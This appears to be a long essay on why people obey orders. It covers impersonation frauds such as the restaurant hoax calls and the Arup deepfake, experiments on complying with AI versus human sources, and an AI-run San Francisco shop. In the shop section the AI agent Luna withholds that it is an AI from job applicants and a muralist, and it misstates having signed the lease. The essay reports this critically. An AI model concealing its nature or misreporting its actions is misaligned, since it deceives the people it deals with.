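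Neither study varied the source of the order, which limits what they show about unknown sources. Both used a telephone call in a doctor's name, and neither compared it with the same order from a doctor the nurse knew, an unidentified clerk, or no stated source. They support only the narrower finding that recipients followed a bad order from someone who plausibly claimed the right office when they were alone and could not easily judge its content. When recipients knew the subject and had someone to ask, they mostly did not follow it.

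### The hoax calls to restaurants

For about a decade ending in 2004, a man called fast-food restaurants across the United States, said he was a police officer, and persuaded managers to detain and search their employees. The best-documented call was to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004.

News On 6's *Woman Awarded Millions After Strip Search* reports, based on the later lawsuit, that the caller described a young female employee to the assistant manager who answered, accused the employee of stealing from a customer, and demanded a strip search. The description could have fit someone at many restaurants. The assistant manager matched it to an 18-year-old working that evening and took her to the back office. The caller also claimed to be in touch with the restaurant's manager, so his order seemed to come from both the police and the company.

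After the search, the caller told the assistant manager to find someone to watch the employee, because the restaurant was busy and she had to keep returning to the counter. She asked a cook, who refused to do what the caller wanted. She then telephoned her fiancé, who did not work there. With him in the office and the caller giving instructions, the abuse became sexual. The employee was in the office for three and a half hours.

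It ended when the assistant manager asked a maintenance worker to take over. He listened to the caller, refused, and said something was wrong. The assistant manager then phoned the restaurant's manager, whom the caller had supposedly been speaking to, and found that she had been at home asleep.

A court sentenced the fiancé to five years in prison for sexual abuse, and the assistant manager received probation for a misdemeanour. Prosecutors charged a Florida man with making the call. He went on trial in 2006 and faced up to 15 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006). The jury acquitted him on every charge, including impersonating a police officer, according to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal, so no court has established who the caller was.

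The caller failed nearly every part of Barnard's authentication. The assistant manager did not know whether he held the position he claimed, and even a real police officer has no authority to tell a restaurant to undress its staff. The zone of indifference cannot by itself explain her obedience, because strip-searching a colleague is far outside what someone expects when taking a restaurant job. She later said that she had believed the man was a policeman, and that belief seems to have led her to obey an order she should have refused because of its content.

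Yet a cook and a maintenance worker both refused the caller's orders that evening. Neither had special training, and the caller claimed the same authority over them. The cook declined to take part but left the assistant manager to carry on, so the abuse continued. It ended after the maintenance worker's refusal led her to check the caller's story. A single refusal therefore protects an organization only if someone else hears about it and acts.

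McDonald's knew about the calls before the 2004 incident and had given its managers guidance on them several times, according to *McDonald's Response*, a company statement published by ABC News. Its operations manual forbade all searches and told staff to try to get the caller's name and number and call the local police at once. But a Kentucky appeals court upheld $5 million in punitive damages to the employee because the company could have prevented the incident by alerting and training its staff, according to ABA Journal's *Appeals Court OKs $5M in Punitives for Victim of Phone Hoax*. The judges noted about 30 such incidents at the chain's restaurants. They also let the assistant manager who had obeyed the caller keep $400,000 in punitive damages, reduced from $1 million, which means the law treated her as partly a victim of the company's failure to warn her.

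The caller chose which restaurants to ring and could try another when a manager hung up. Nobody recorded how many managers hung up, so we can't use the thirty incidents to estimate how often managers obeyed.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design company, paid HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to criminals who had impersonated the firm's senior staff. Arup has more than 18,000 people in 34 offices (Fortune, 2024), so an employee in Hong Kong might well receive an instruction from a senior person in London whom they had rarely or never met.

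The fraud began in the middle of the month with a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The South China Morning Post reports that the message was about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious, and the fraud might have failed then.

The employee then joined a video conference in which every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The deepfakes looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several other people from the company. The criminals had made them from publicly available video and audio, according to Business Insider India's report of the police account. Police said that the fraudsters had prepared the footage beforehand, and that the figures on the screen gave instructions without holding any real conversation.

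The meeting settled the employee's doubts. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, and realized what had happened only after contacting the firm's headquarters. Hong Kong police told AFP that all of the money had gone by the time they received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). According to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*, Arup confirmed to the Financial Times that "fake voices and images were used" but did not give details.

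The employee doubted the first message, and the video call that settled the doubt looked like a better check on the source than most people make, so it would be unfair to call this blind obedience. But the call was forged. Until a few years earlier, seeing several colleagues in a video meeting had been very good evidence that they were there, and the police said this was the first fake video conference of its kind they had seen in the city. Barnard expected methods of authentication to change with technology while the principle stayed the same. Here, the employee still accepted the sight of colleagues on video as proof after technology had made it possible to fake.

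Secrecy mattered as much as the faces, perhaps more. A chief financial officer in Britain who directly instructs an employee in Hong Kong skips everyone between them, which breaks Barnard's rule about using the complete line of communication. The phrase "secret transaction" explained the skipping and gave the employee a reason not to mention the payments to colleagues, which made the employee about as isolated as a nurse alone on an evening ward. The employee could have asked somebody before each of the 15 transfers, but doing so would have meant breaking the supposed secrecy.

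In the Arup case, criminals used AI to impersonate the senders of the orders, but nothing suggests that an AI system decided which payments to order. The case is relevant to AI mainly because it shows how easily the usual signs of a known office can now be copied.

### A question about a book

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive began receiving WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They came from an unfamiliar number but carried Vigna's picture. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* reports that the messages announced a big acquisition, told the executive to sign a non-disclosure agreement immediately, and claimed that the Italian market regulator and stock exchange already knew about the deal.

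Then the supposed Vigna telephoned. The voice was a good imitation, down to the southern Italian accent, according to *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024). The caller said he was using a strange number because the matter was too confidential for his usual phone. He said the deal might run into difficulties connected with China and required a currency-hedge transaction, a trade that protects against movements in exchange rates.

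The executive grew suspicious and noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation. The Star's *Ferrari narrowly dodges deepfake scam simulating deal-hungry CEO* (2024) reports that he then apologized and said he needed to identify the caller. When he asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before, the call ended at once.

Like the plan used on Arup, this one involved a senior figure, a confidential deal and a reason for the unusual channel. The target, however, relied on different evidence, a recommendation that had passed privately between two people. Anyone can collect recordings of a chief executive's face and voice, but the impostor had no way to look up the recommendation.

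The executive was also lucky to know Vigna well enough to have talked about books with him and, it seems, to risk an awkward moment if the caller was real. The Arup employee may have had no private conversation with the chief financial officer to draw on. A junior employee who fears the boss may also find it hard to say "I need to identify you." The failure of this attempt therefore doesn't show whether the same call would have failed with someone more junior. An organization can give everyone a check similar to the book question, such as calling back on a known number, but it has to arrange this beforehand.

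### How common is successful impersonation?

A few famous cases cannot show how often people fall for impersonated orders. The closest official figures are the Federal Bureau of Investigation's totals for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals take over or imitate an email account, or use another channel such as a telephone number or a video meeting, to get a business or individual to send money.

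The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives these figures:

| Year | Complaints of business email compromise | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |

The average loss in 2025 was about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost the people who complained to the centre more in total.

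These numbers are too large for impersonation to work only on the unusually gullible, but they don't give a success rate. The FBI counts complaints, and someone who recognizes a fake request from the finance director will usually just delete it. The total is therefore mostly a count of frauds that worked, at least until someone noticed. The same 24,768 complaints could come from a million attempts, with about one in 40 succeeding, or from a hundred million, with about one in 4,000 succeeding. The total also leaves out victims who were too embarrassed to report the fraud or never discovered it, so it isn't a firm count of successes either.

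Many of the complaints are not about orders in Barnard's sense either. In one case the FBI describes, an elderly home-buyer in Missouri received an email that appeared to come from the title company handling the purchase, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The buyer expected to pay the title company, which had no authority over the buyer, and the criminals changed where the money went. A clerk who pays an invoice forged in a supplier's name is in a similar position. These people trusted a source they dealt with, but they were not obeying a superior. The FBI does not separate their complaints from those of people who obeyed a supposed superior.

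Only 135 of the complaints from 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1 per cent of the total. The true figures are probably higher, because the count depends on what victims report, and someone who receives a well-written email cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. The FBI likewise believes that many victims of investment scams do not realize how far AI was involved. Still, nearly all of the reported losses came from frauds in which nobody mentioned a deepfake, and criminals were stealing billions this way before convincing fake video was easy to make.

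In each of these frauds, the criminal claims a role that the recipient already obeys or trusts, as the caller in Hofling's study did. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that people do not care where orders come from. If employees would act on any sensible-looking instruction, criminals would not need to copy a chief executive's accent or fill a video meeting with imitation colleagues, and the restaurant caller would not have needed to pose as a policeman. They do these things because an anonymous request for money would fail, or at least because they expect it to.

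The frauds are a poorer guide to how people respond to routine orders about boxes and bays. Someone asked to transfer several million dollars has a reason to think about who is asking, unlike someone told to use bay 6. People may check the source of a routine order far less carefully, but the frauds provide almost no evidence on this because thieves have little interest in giving such orders.

Criminals who break into a real account need much less disguise, because the message comes from the right address, perhaps as a reply in a conversation the recipient remembers. As far as the recipient can tell, the sender holds the position and the position covers the request, so two parts of Barnard's authentication appear to be in order. The third part, whether the office really authorized the message, is the hardest for someone reading an email to judge. In April 2025, according to the FBI, a city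 government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The people who acted on the instruction missed the fraud, but the receiving bank raised the alarm because the FBI had asked it to freeze the same account a month earlier, over the Missouri house purchase. The sending bank was able to recall the money.

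## Do people obey an AI as readily as a human?

Hofling's nurses, the restaurant staff and the Arup employee all thought that a person was giving them orders. They might have been more careful, or behaved the same, if they had believed the orders came from an AI. A few researchers have tested this by giving people identical instructions and changing only whether the source is an AI or a human.

### The coins task

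Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) made the most careful comparison in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*. In December 2025 they recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, and one vanished every second. The participant could press a "Stop" button at any moment and keep ten cents for each remaining coin, so pressing it immediately would earn $2.

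The instructions also included a rule to press the button only after the minus sign on the screen changed to a plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, but participants did not know in advance how long the wait would be. By then 12 coins were gone, so obeying cost $1.20. Breaking the rule carried no punishment and harmed no one.

About half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest read that another American Prolific user had. They had to identify the source correctly before continuing, and they saw a reminder just before the coins appeared. Both descriptions were partly true. The researchers had explained the task to ChatGPT in 100 separate chats and asked whether it would impose the rule, and it chose to in 45. In an earlier pilot, 28 per cent of 291 Prolific users had made the same choice. But ChatGPT did not invent the rule, so the order originated with an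 AI only in a limited sense.

The rule attributed to ChatGPT got 64.3 per cent compliance, and the rule attributed to a human got 63.9 per cent.

The researchers had predicted that people would obey the human more. A study can miss a difference because it is too small, so they also checked how large a difference their data could rule out. They could exclude any gap of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction, so if ChatGPT had less authority than a stranger in this task, the difference was small. They took the 6.7-point margin from earlier work on how much participants change their behaviour to please an experimenter.

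Participants' beliefs about the rule hardly differed between the two sources either. They guessed that 68 per cent of other people would obey ChatGPT's rule and 67 per cent would obey the human's, and they rated breaking the two rules as about equally inappropriate. Their trust in both sources was slightly below the middle of the scale. Among those given ChatGPT's rule, people who liked AI were no more likely to obey than people who disliked it.

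Social pressure also made people more willing to follow ChatGPT's rule. The researchers asked participants whether they would follow the rule if various shares of the other participants disapproved of breaking it. For ChatGPT's rule, compliance rose from 44 per cent when almost nobody disapproved to 74 per cent when almost everybody did. For the human's rule, it rose from 44 to 80 per cent, and the two sources did not differ significantly at any level of disapproval. Unlike the colleagues whose pressure Barnard described, these participants had no shared stake and never met, yet many said they would follow a pointless rule if enough strangers expected it.

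The findings on closeness are harder to interpret. Participants showed how close they felt to each source by sliding two circles together on an 11-point scale, and they felt much closer to a fellow Prolific user (5.7 on average) than to ChatGPT (3.9). Those who felt closer to their own rule-setter were more willing to follow the rule, whatever share of the others disapproved of breaking it. When about half disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, for instance, 70 per cent of those who felt relatively close to ChatGPT would have followed it, against 51 per cent of those who felt distant. But when coins were actually disappearing, the gap between these groups was only five percentage points and not statistically significant.

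If closeness made people obey, they should have obeyed ChatGPT less than the human, since they felt much less close to it. Some people may both feel close to others easily and take rules seriously. Suri and colleagues did not try to change how close anyone felt, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

### Whose authority were they obeying?

Despite the study's title, neither source was much of an authority figure. The human source was another Prolific user with no authority over the participants, so the study compared ChatGPT only with a stranger. A depot clerk would be comparing an AI scheduler with the shift manager, who has authority of position.

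It may not have mattered that the rule came from a stranger. In related work, the same researchers found similar compliance whether the rule came from the experimenter, a supporter of the participant's own political party, a political opponent or an anonymous stranger. Suri and colleagues add that compliance is also similar in studies that never disclose who set the rule. Of all these experiments, those studies come closest to testing an unsourced order, and people seem to have obeyed without needing to know the source.

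But every participant knew that researchers were running the study and paying for it. They may have treated the rule as part of the researchers' instructions, regardless of who had supposedly chosen it. Coleman expected wage-earners to accept orders from a deputy about as readily as from the person they first agreed to obey, and participants may have seen ChatGPT as the researchers' deputy. If so, the experiment suggests that people will accept an AI as a delegate of somebody they already work for, but it is weaker evidence about how they would respond to an AI that acts on nobody's behalf.

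Experiments with robots give some support to the idea that the role matters more than who or what fills it. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) describes an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which each participant worked with a human and a robot and was influenced more by whichever had authority. But other results conflict. One team found that people complied more with a robot that seemed to outrank the experimenter, while another found that they complied more with a robot that had no authority.

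The stakes in the coins task were also tiny. Suri and colleagues paid each participant a bonus for only one of the study's four parts, picked at random, so obeying cost about 30 cents on average if each part was equally likely to be picked. Participants made one decision, online and alone. Unlike the staff of Andon Market, a shop where an AI directs people, they had no employer who could dismiss them. Even so, more than a third broke the rule, regardless of who or what had set it.

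### Unethical instructions from an AI supervisor

People seem less willing to obey an AI than a human when told to do something wrong. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, in which people consistently followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The fourth experiment gave participants a financial incentive, so the difference does not depend entirely on what people say they would do when nothing is at stake.

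The researchers attribute the difference in compliance to perceived mind, the extent to which people believe that something can think, plan and feel. In the first experiment, people's ratings of the supervisor's mind helped account for the difference. These ratings couldn't establish that perceived mind caused it, so the researchers then varied perceived mind directly, comparing two AI supervisors in one experiment and two human supervisors in another. This let them separate the effect of perceived mind from the effect of the supervisor being human.

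Perceived mind fits Barnard's account of authority of leadership. People may suspend their own moral judgement for a respected manager because they think the manager has already considered whether the order is right. Someone who believes that an AI supervisor understands nothing has no such reason to defer to it.

Lanz and colleagues also found that the size of the gap varied with participants' age and their general tendency to comply without dissent. An organization's most obedient employees may therefore respond to an AI's unethical instructions differently from the average participant.

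These experiments predate current models. The article appeared online in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, so few participants can have had much experience with an AI that could discuss their work sensibly. If people resist an AI's instructions because they see less of a mind in it, that resistance could weaken as they come to attribute more understanding to AI systems. People can discount an instruction for coming from an AI only if they know its source, which is one argument for a duty to disclose it.

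### Ethical advice from an AI supervisor

People follow an AI supervisor less than a human one even when it recommends something good, so we can't conclude from their lower obedience to bad recommendations that they watch an AI's ethics more closely.

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, ran six experiments in which a total of 1,642 participants imagined themselves as employees. In the first, the company was organizing environmental volunteering at weekends. Participants said how many of the year's 832 weekend hours they would give, then read an email from their supervisor recommending 416, and could then change their answer. The supervisor was either "Manager Wang" or "Algorithm CSD300". Participants saw an organization chart that placed the supervisor above them, and read that the supervisor evaluated their performance every day.

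The researchers measured compliance as the share of the distance that a person moved towards the recommendation:

compliance = (final hours − initial hours) ÷ (416 − initial hours)

Someone who first offered 100 hours and then raised this to 258 would score 0.5. The average score was 0.67 with the human supervisor and 0.34 with the AI. The standardized effect size was 0.30, which is fairly small, and the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). It was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI.

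This measure is also flawed because it can give extreme scores when a participant's first offer is close to 416 hours. Someone who first offered 400 hours and then cut this to 300 would score −6.25. A handful of such participants could sharply lower a group's average, and scores in the AI group were nearly three times as spread out as those in the human group. The second experiment is more convincing. Students imagined a charity walk in which their supervisor recommended 14,000 steps a day. Average compliance was 0.64 with a human supervisor and 0.45 with an AI, and the difference in spread was much smaller.

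Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to evaluation apprehension, the worry that somebody will think badly of you. In a later experiment, a human or AI supervisor recommended that participants give 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus to a colleague in difficulty. Participants said they worried less that the AI would look down on them if they performed poorly. Compliance with the AI rose when the researchers made it seem more human, and people who readily see human qualities in machines also complied with it more.

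This is compatible with the perceived-mind explanation, since a supervisor without a mind cannot think badly of anyone. It also suggests that people obey a human boss partly because they care what the boss thinks of them. If a clerk gives up a Saturday because the shift manager will remember it, the clerk might not do the same for a scheduling program that records the same information.

Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that an AI supervisor has less moral influence than a human one, whether good or bad. But both predate current models, and Xu's participants imagined an employer rather than working for one.

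### When the AI gives reasons

A newer experiment suggests the opposite. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's studies, in which people gave obviously wrong answers because everybody else in the room had done so. They used moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group of participants joined a video call with six actors, most of whom answered before them. Another group heard a supposed AI, actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice, give a brief answer, and a third heard it add a sentence or two of justification. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the AI, by design, gave an answer that went against the usual moral view.

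On the researchers' index of conformity, where a lower score means more conformity, people who faced a human majority in the call scored 1.12. Those who heard the AI's reasons scored 1.23, and those who heard only its answers scored 1.56. So an AI that explained its answers could sway moral judgements nearly as much as a group of people.

Nobody gave an order in this study, and there were only about 40 people in each group. In Simon's terms, an AI that changes someone's mind by arguing that option B saves more lives is persuading them. An AI with little authority could still get people to act on its recommendations this way, and current models are far better at giving reasons than a set of recordings.

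### Does the source matter only at the edge of the zone?

People might care who gives an order only at the edge of the zone of indifference, which would reconcile the coins task with the experiments on unethical instructions. A pointless rule about a plus sign is harmless, so people would follow it as readily from an AI as from a human. An unethical instruction would make them think, and they would then notice who is asking.

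This may be right, but the evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in much more than the harmfulness of the order.

| Study | What the source asked for | Human source | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | Wait, and lose $1.20 | A stranger | Same compliance |
| Lanz and colleagues | Unethical acts | A supervisor | Less compliance |
| Xu and colleagues | Volunteering, walking, giving | A supervisor | Less compliance |
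| Venerina and colleagues | Nothing; it only gave its opinion | Six fellow participants | Less influence, unless it gave reasons |

Who the human was could explain the pattern just as well as whether the request was harmful. People followed an AI less readily than a human supervisor, even when the request was to do good, but as readily as a human stranger. A human supervisor may have authority that neither an AI nor a stranger has. The studies also come from different years and countries, and people had grown much more used to AI by December 2025.

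The coins rule is also a poor example of an order inside the zone. More than a third of participants broke it, and most of the Prolific users in the pilot would not have imposed it. In Barnard's scheme, an order like that lies near the neutral line, so if the source mattered at the edge of the zone, an effect could reasonably have been expected here. Keeping the synthesis requires arguing that people attend to the source when they have moral objections to an order, but not when following it loses them money.

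The source of an order also mattered in at least one study where the task was harmless. McClurg reports that Cormier and colleagues asked people to continue a tedious computer task, and that people protested significantly more when a robot ran the experiment than when a human did. The study used a physical robot and predates current language models, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are indifferent to the source of any harmless order.

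None of these experiments varied both the source and the harmfulness of an order. Suri and colleagues suggest giving the rule more moral weight as a next step. Researchers who study advice have come closer by giving people honest or dishonest tips from a human or an AI, but advice, unlike an order, leaves the choice to the recipient. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants received instructions to cheat, and many refused to comply fully, even though doing so would have earned them more. Those instructions always came from a human, so the experiment shows the effect of harmful content but not the effect of the source.

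A proper test could use the saline depot. Half of the clerks would get their orders from the shift manager and half from an AI scheduler. In each half, some would be told to move boxes to bay 6 and others to put new expiry dates on old saline. The synthesis predicts a pattern such as 98 per cent moving the boxes whoever gives the order, but 20 per cent changing the dates for the manager and 10 per cent for the AI.

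Even this would not quite settle the matter, because when nearly everyone obeys, the obedience rates for the AI and the manager can hardly differ. Yet clerks might have asked a colleague about the AI's message before moving the boxes, but moved them for the manager without asking. The researchers would therefore have to record how often people stopped to check as well as how often they obeyed.

### An employee or a tool?

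In a recent experiment, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*) tested whether managers check an AI's work differently when their company calls the AI an employee. The managers were above the AI, so they were approving its work rather than obeying it, but approval is also a kind of acceptance that people can give with more or less thought.

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23 per cent said that their organization listed AI agents on its organization chart or a similar chart. The researchers then gave the managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Some read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from an employee who reported to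 them, either an AI called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex. The documents were the same whichever source was named.

Among the 813 managers in the final analysis, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. Krass also notes this in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, though the more striking result for a subgroup has attracted most of the attention.

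That subgroup is the managers whose companies already had AI agents on the organization chart. When they thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts, their accuracy score, which combines how many errors they caught with how many of their corrections were right, was about 16 per cent lower than under the tool label. The share of errors they caught fell by 7 percentage points from 37 per cent. They also took less responsibility when asked to divide 100 points of accountability, giving themselves about 9 fewer and the AI system about 8 more. Managers in the subgroup who thought a human had written the drafts showed no such drop in accuracy.

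In an interview with Dunham (2026) in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares the effect to naming a spreadsheet. She says that people who find an error in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they start calling it Steve, they may come to believe that Steve made the mistake. One manager told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin, and Krass reports that when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

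If 23 per cent of the final sample had AI agents on the chart, the subgroup had only about 60 managers for each label. The researchers also could not randomly assign which organizations put AI on the chart. Those that did were larger and more often in technology, and their managers used AI more. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and AI use, and none produced the same pattern, but some other difference might. According to Dunham, a July 2026 revision of the paper still gives a fall of about 16 per cent.

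These managers checked the AI employee's work less well themselves but were more likely to ask for another reviewer. The researchers rewarded managers who asked after catching fewer than half of the errors and penalized those who asked after catching more. Half of the subgroup asked when the AI was labeled a tool, and the AI employee label raised this by 22 percentage points. Wiles describes this as "kicking it down the road". But most managers had missed more than half of the errors, so asking for help was often the right decision, and by the researchers' own measure, the label brought this subgroup's requests more into line with how well they had done. Whether the organization ends up with better or worse documents depends on how carefully the next person reads them.

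Afterwards, 22 per cent of the managers in the tool group could not correctly identify the source of the drafts, although they had read about it at the start and knew they were taking part in a study.

When a manager approves a budget drafted by an AI, it goes out in the manager's name. Staff receive it as the manager's order, and it passes every part of Barnard's authentication, so they can follow it even if orders from an AI fall outside their zone of indifference. They are relying on the manager's review, and in this experiment the managers who believed they had used an AI tool caught about 41 per cent of the errors.

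## What has happened where AI systems already direct people?

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, the staff get their instructions directly from an AI agent called Luna, and no manager reads or approves them first. Andon Labs, a startup that tests whether AI systems can run businesses, opened the shop on 10 April 2026. The company gave Luna a corporate card, internet access and $100,000, and told it to make a profit.

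Luna runs on a language model, which Andon Labs has changed at least twice. NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by the AI company Anthropic, when the shop opened. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model in August, and a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5.2 in December. The staff's comments about Luna in spring may therefore not apply to Luna in autumn.

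### What Luna told applicants

Luna wrote a job advertisement, posted it on Indeed and, by its own count, got more than 100 applications. It interviewed about 20 people over Google Meet with the camera off and decided not to tell them it was an AI unless they asked. One applicant could not understand why the interviewer would not show its face. When somebody at Andon Labs asked about the decision, Luna replied that mentioning AI in the listing would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Good Morning America quotes a milder description from Andon's website, that Luna disclosed its identity when asked but "didn't always lead with it".

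If Luna's prediction was right, people care whether their boss is an AI, at least before they have worked for one. But testing the prediction would have required advertising the same job with and without saying that the boss was an AI, then comparing the number of replies.

Luna hired Felix Johnson as store lead. He told NBC News that he had been wary because Indeed carries a lot of AI scams, and that the interview left him impressed, "a little jarred and very surprised". By opening day the whole staff must have known about the AI, because a chalkboard outside the door announced the first AI-run store. In Barnard's theory, people agree to a broad range of orders when they join, and Johnson could take the AI into account when he did. Anyone who hated the idea could turn the job down, so the people who stayed were probably more comfortable with an AI boss than the average shop worker would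 be.

The painter who did the shop's mural had less warning. Luna messaged several local businesses through Yelp, attaching a smiling moon face it had designed, and chose one of them. The painter told NBC News that they did not know at first that they were dealing with an AI, and that the job "felt a bit like a scam" until they confronted Luna. The painter avoids AI on principle but finished the mural anyway, explaining, "I am just a worker trying to do a job". They asked NBC News not to name them in case Luna retaliated.

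The mural commission is the closest case at Andon Market to an AI-originated order passing unnoticed. The painter would not willingly have worked for an AI but took instructions from one for some time, because a request to paint a wall looks the same whoever writes it. After finding out, the painter felt differently about the job but still did it. However, a commission is closer to Simon's sales contract than to employment. The painter sold one specified mural and never gave Luna the right to choose further tasks, so Luna had little authority for the painter to question.

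### A day's work under Luna

Luna orders stock, deals with suppliers, sets the rota, sends the staff written messages and examines still images from a security camera. The staff do the work that requires a person on site, such as cleaning, unpacking and greeting customers. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that no human approved its stock orders or changes to employees' schedules beforehand. Luna's statements are not always reliable, since it told NBC News that it had signed the shop's lease, which a human had to sign. But the state of the rota suggests that nobody was checking it very closely.

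Before the shop opened, Luna arranged for an internet router to arrive at 8 a.m. on a Sunday and only then asked Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, whether she could be there to set it up. The day after the opening, Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee asking for someone to come in, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It also approved a seven-day working week, which can oblige an employer in California to pay extra. Andon Labs would carry the legal risk, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing a report by The Decoder.

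Barnard thought that people in senior posts lose their authority when they prove ignorant of actual conditions. Something similar happened with minor instructions at a San Francisco store run by an AI called Luna. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview with Felix, a clerk who sometimes ignores Luna when it tells him to check something in the back, because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. (IEEE Spectrum gives Felix's surname as Carson, but NBC News and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) both give it as Johnson.)

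An instruction to look in the stockroom should fall well within a shop assistant's zone of indifference, because it is dull, easy and exactly what the job involves. Felix questioned it because following it seemed bad for the shop, so it failed one of Barnard's four conditions. He said nothing to suggest that he ignored it because it came from an AI. He called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees need time off. A human manager who ran the shop from another city using photographs might have sent the same message and got the same response.

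The staff followed the sales rules even when they were absurd. In September, Felix refused to sell a soda to an SFGate reporter and told the reporter to pick up a telephone and ask Luna. Luna misheard the brand name Olipop as "lollipop". In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division found Luna offline, and the employee on duty could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorized it. The visitors then spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

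Workers will skip an order about the stockroom yet turn away a customer holding money, possibly because the telephone rule carries more weight than anything Luna could order on its own account. The staff know that Andon Labs, which pays their wages, designed the experiment to have Luna handle the sales. A clerk who took the cash would be breaking the company's arrangement, while a clerk who stays on the sales floor is only using common sense about one of Luna's messages. None of the staff has publicly explained why they treat the two differently.

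Another part-time employee, who had worked there from the start, told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". Felix told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna, an AI boss, had decided to fire an employee. Andon Labs said it knew of no earlier case of an AI boss doing so. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those 17, nobody else was on duty and the shop opened 68 minutes late.

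Six days before hiring, Luna wrote an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But the handbook then dropped out of the memory Luna used day to day. TechFeed reports that Luna recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals.

The same worker disregarded direct instructions. Citing Andon Labs' post, Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then refused, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker announced a second trip to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

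Putting the published accounts together, the decision went like this:

1. Staff at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the worker was the right fit.
2. Luna found the rules and proposed a warning.
3. The staff pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning.
4. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.
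5. Luna advised that a person should break the news in a conversation. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* likewise reports that Luna moved from recommending a warning to recommending dismissal only after further prompting. The employer told Luna to reread the rules, asked whether the employee was the right fit, and then objected that a warning had already been tried. These prompts made the employer's own view fairly plain and may have strongly influenced Luna's recommendation.

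To see how much the choice of model mattered, Andon Labs replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. In a separate test by the company, GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for flattering its users, chose dismissal in only 20 per cent of runs. Three runs per model give only rough figures. If the replays included the staff's prompts, the results also reflect how each model responds to a hint from its employer, not just how strict it would be on its own.

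Left alone, Luna was not strict at all. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Inc., in an article reprinted by The Star, that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". After the first ten late mornings, anyone working there could see that the handbook was not being enforced. Luna's leniency makes the worker's behaviour hard to interpret. The worker may have taken orders less seriously because they came from an AI, or may have been late for any boss who did nothing about it.

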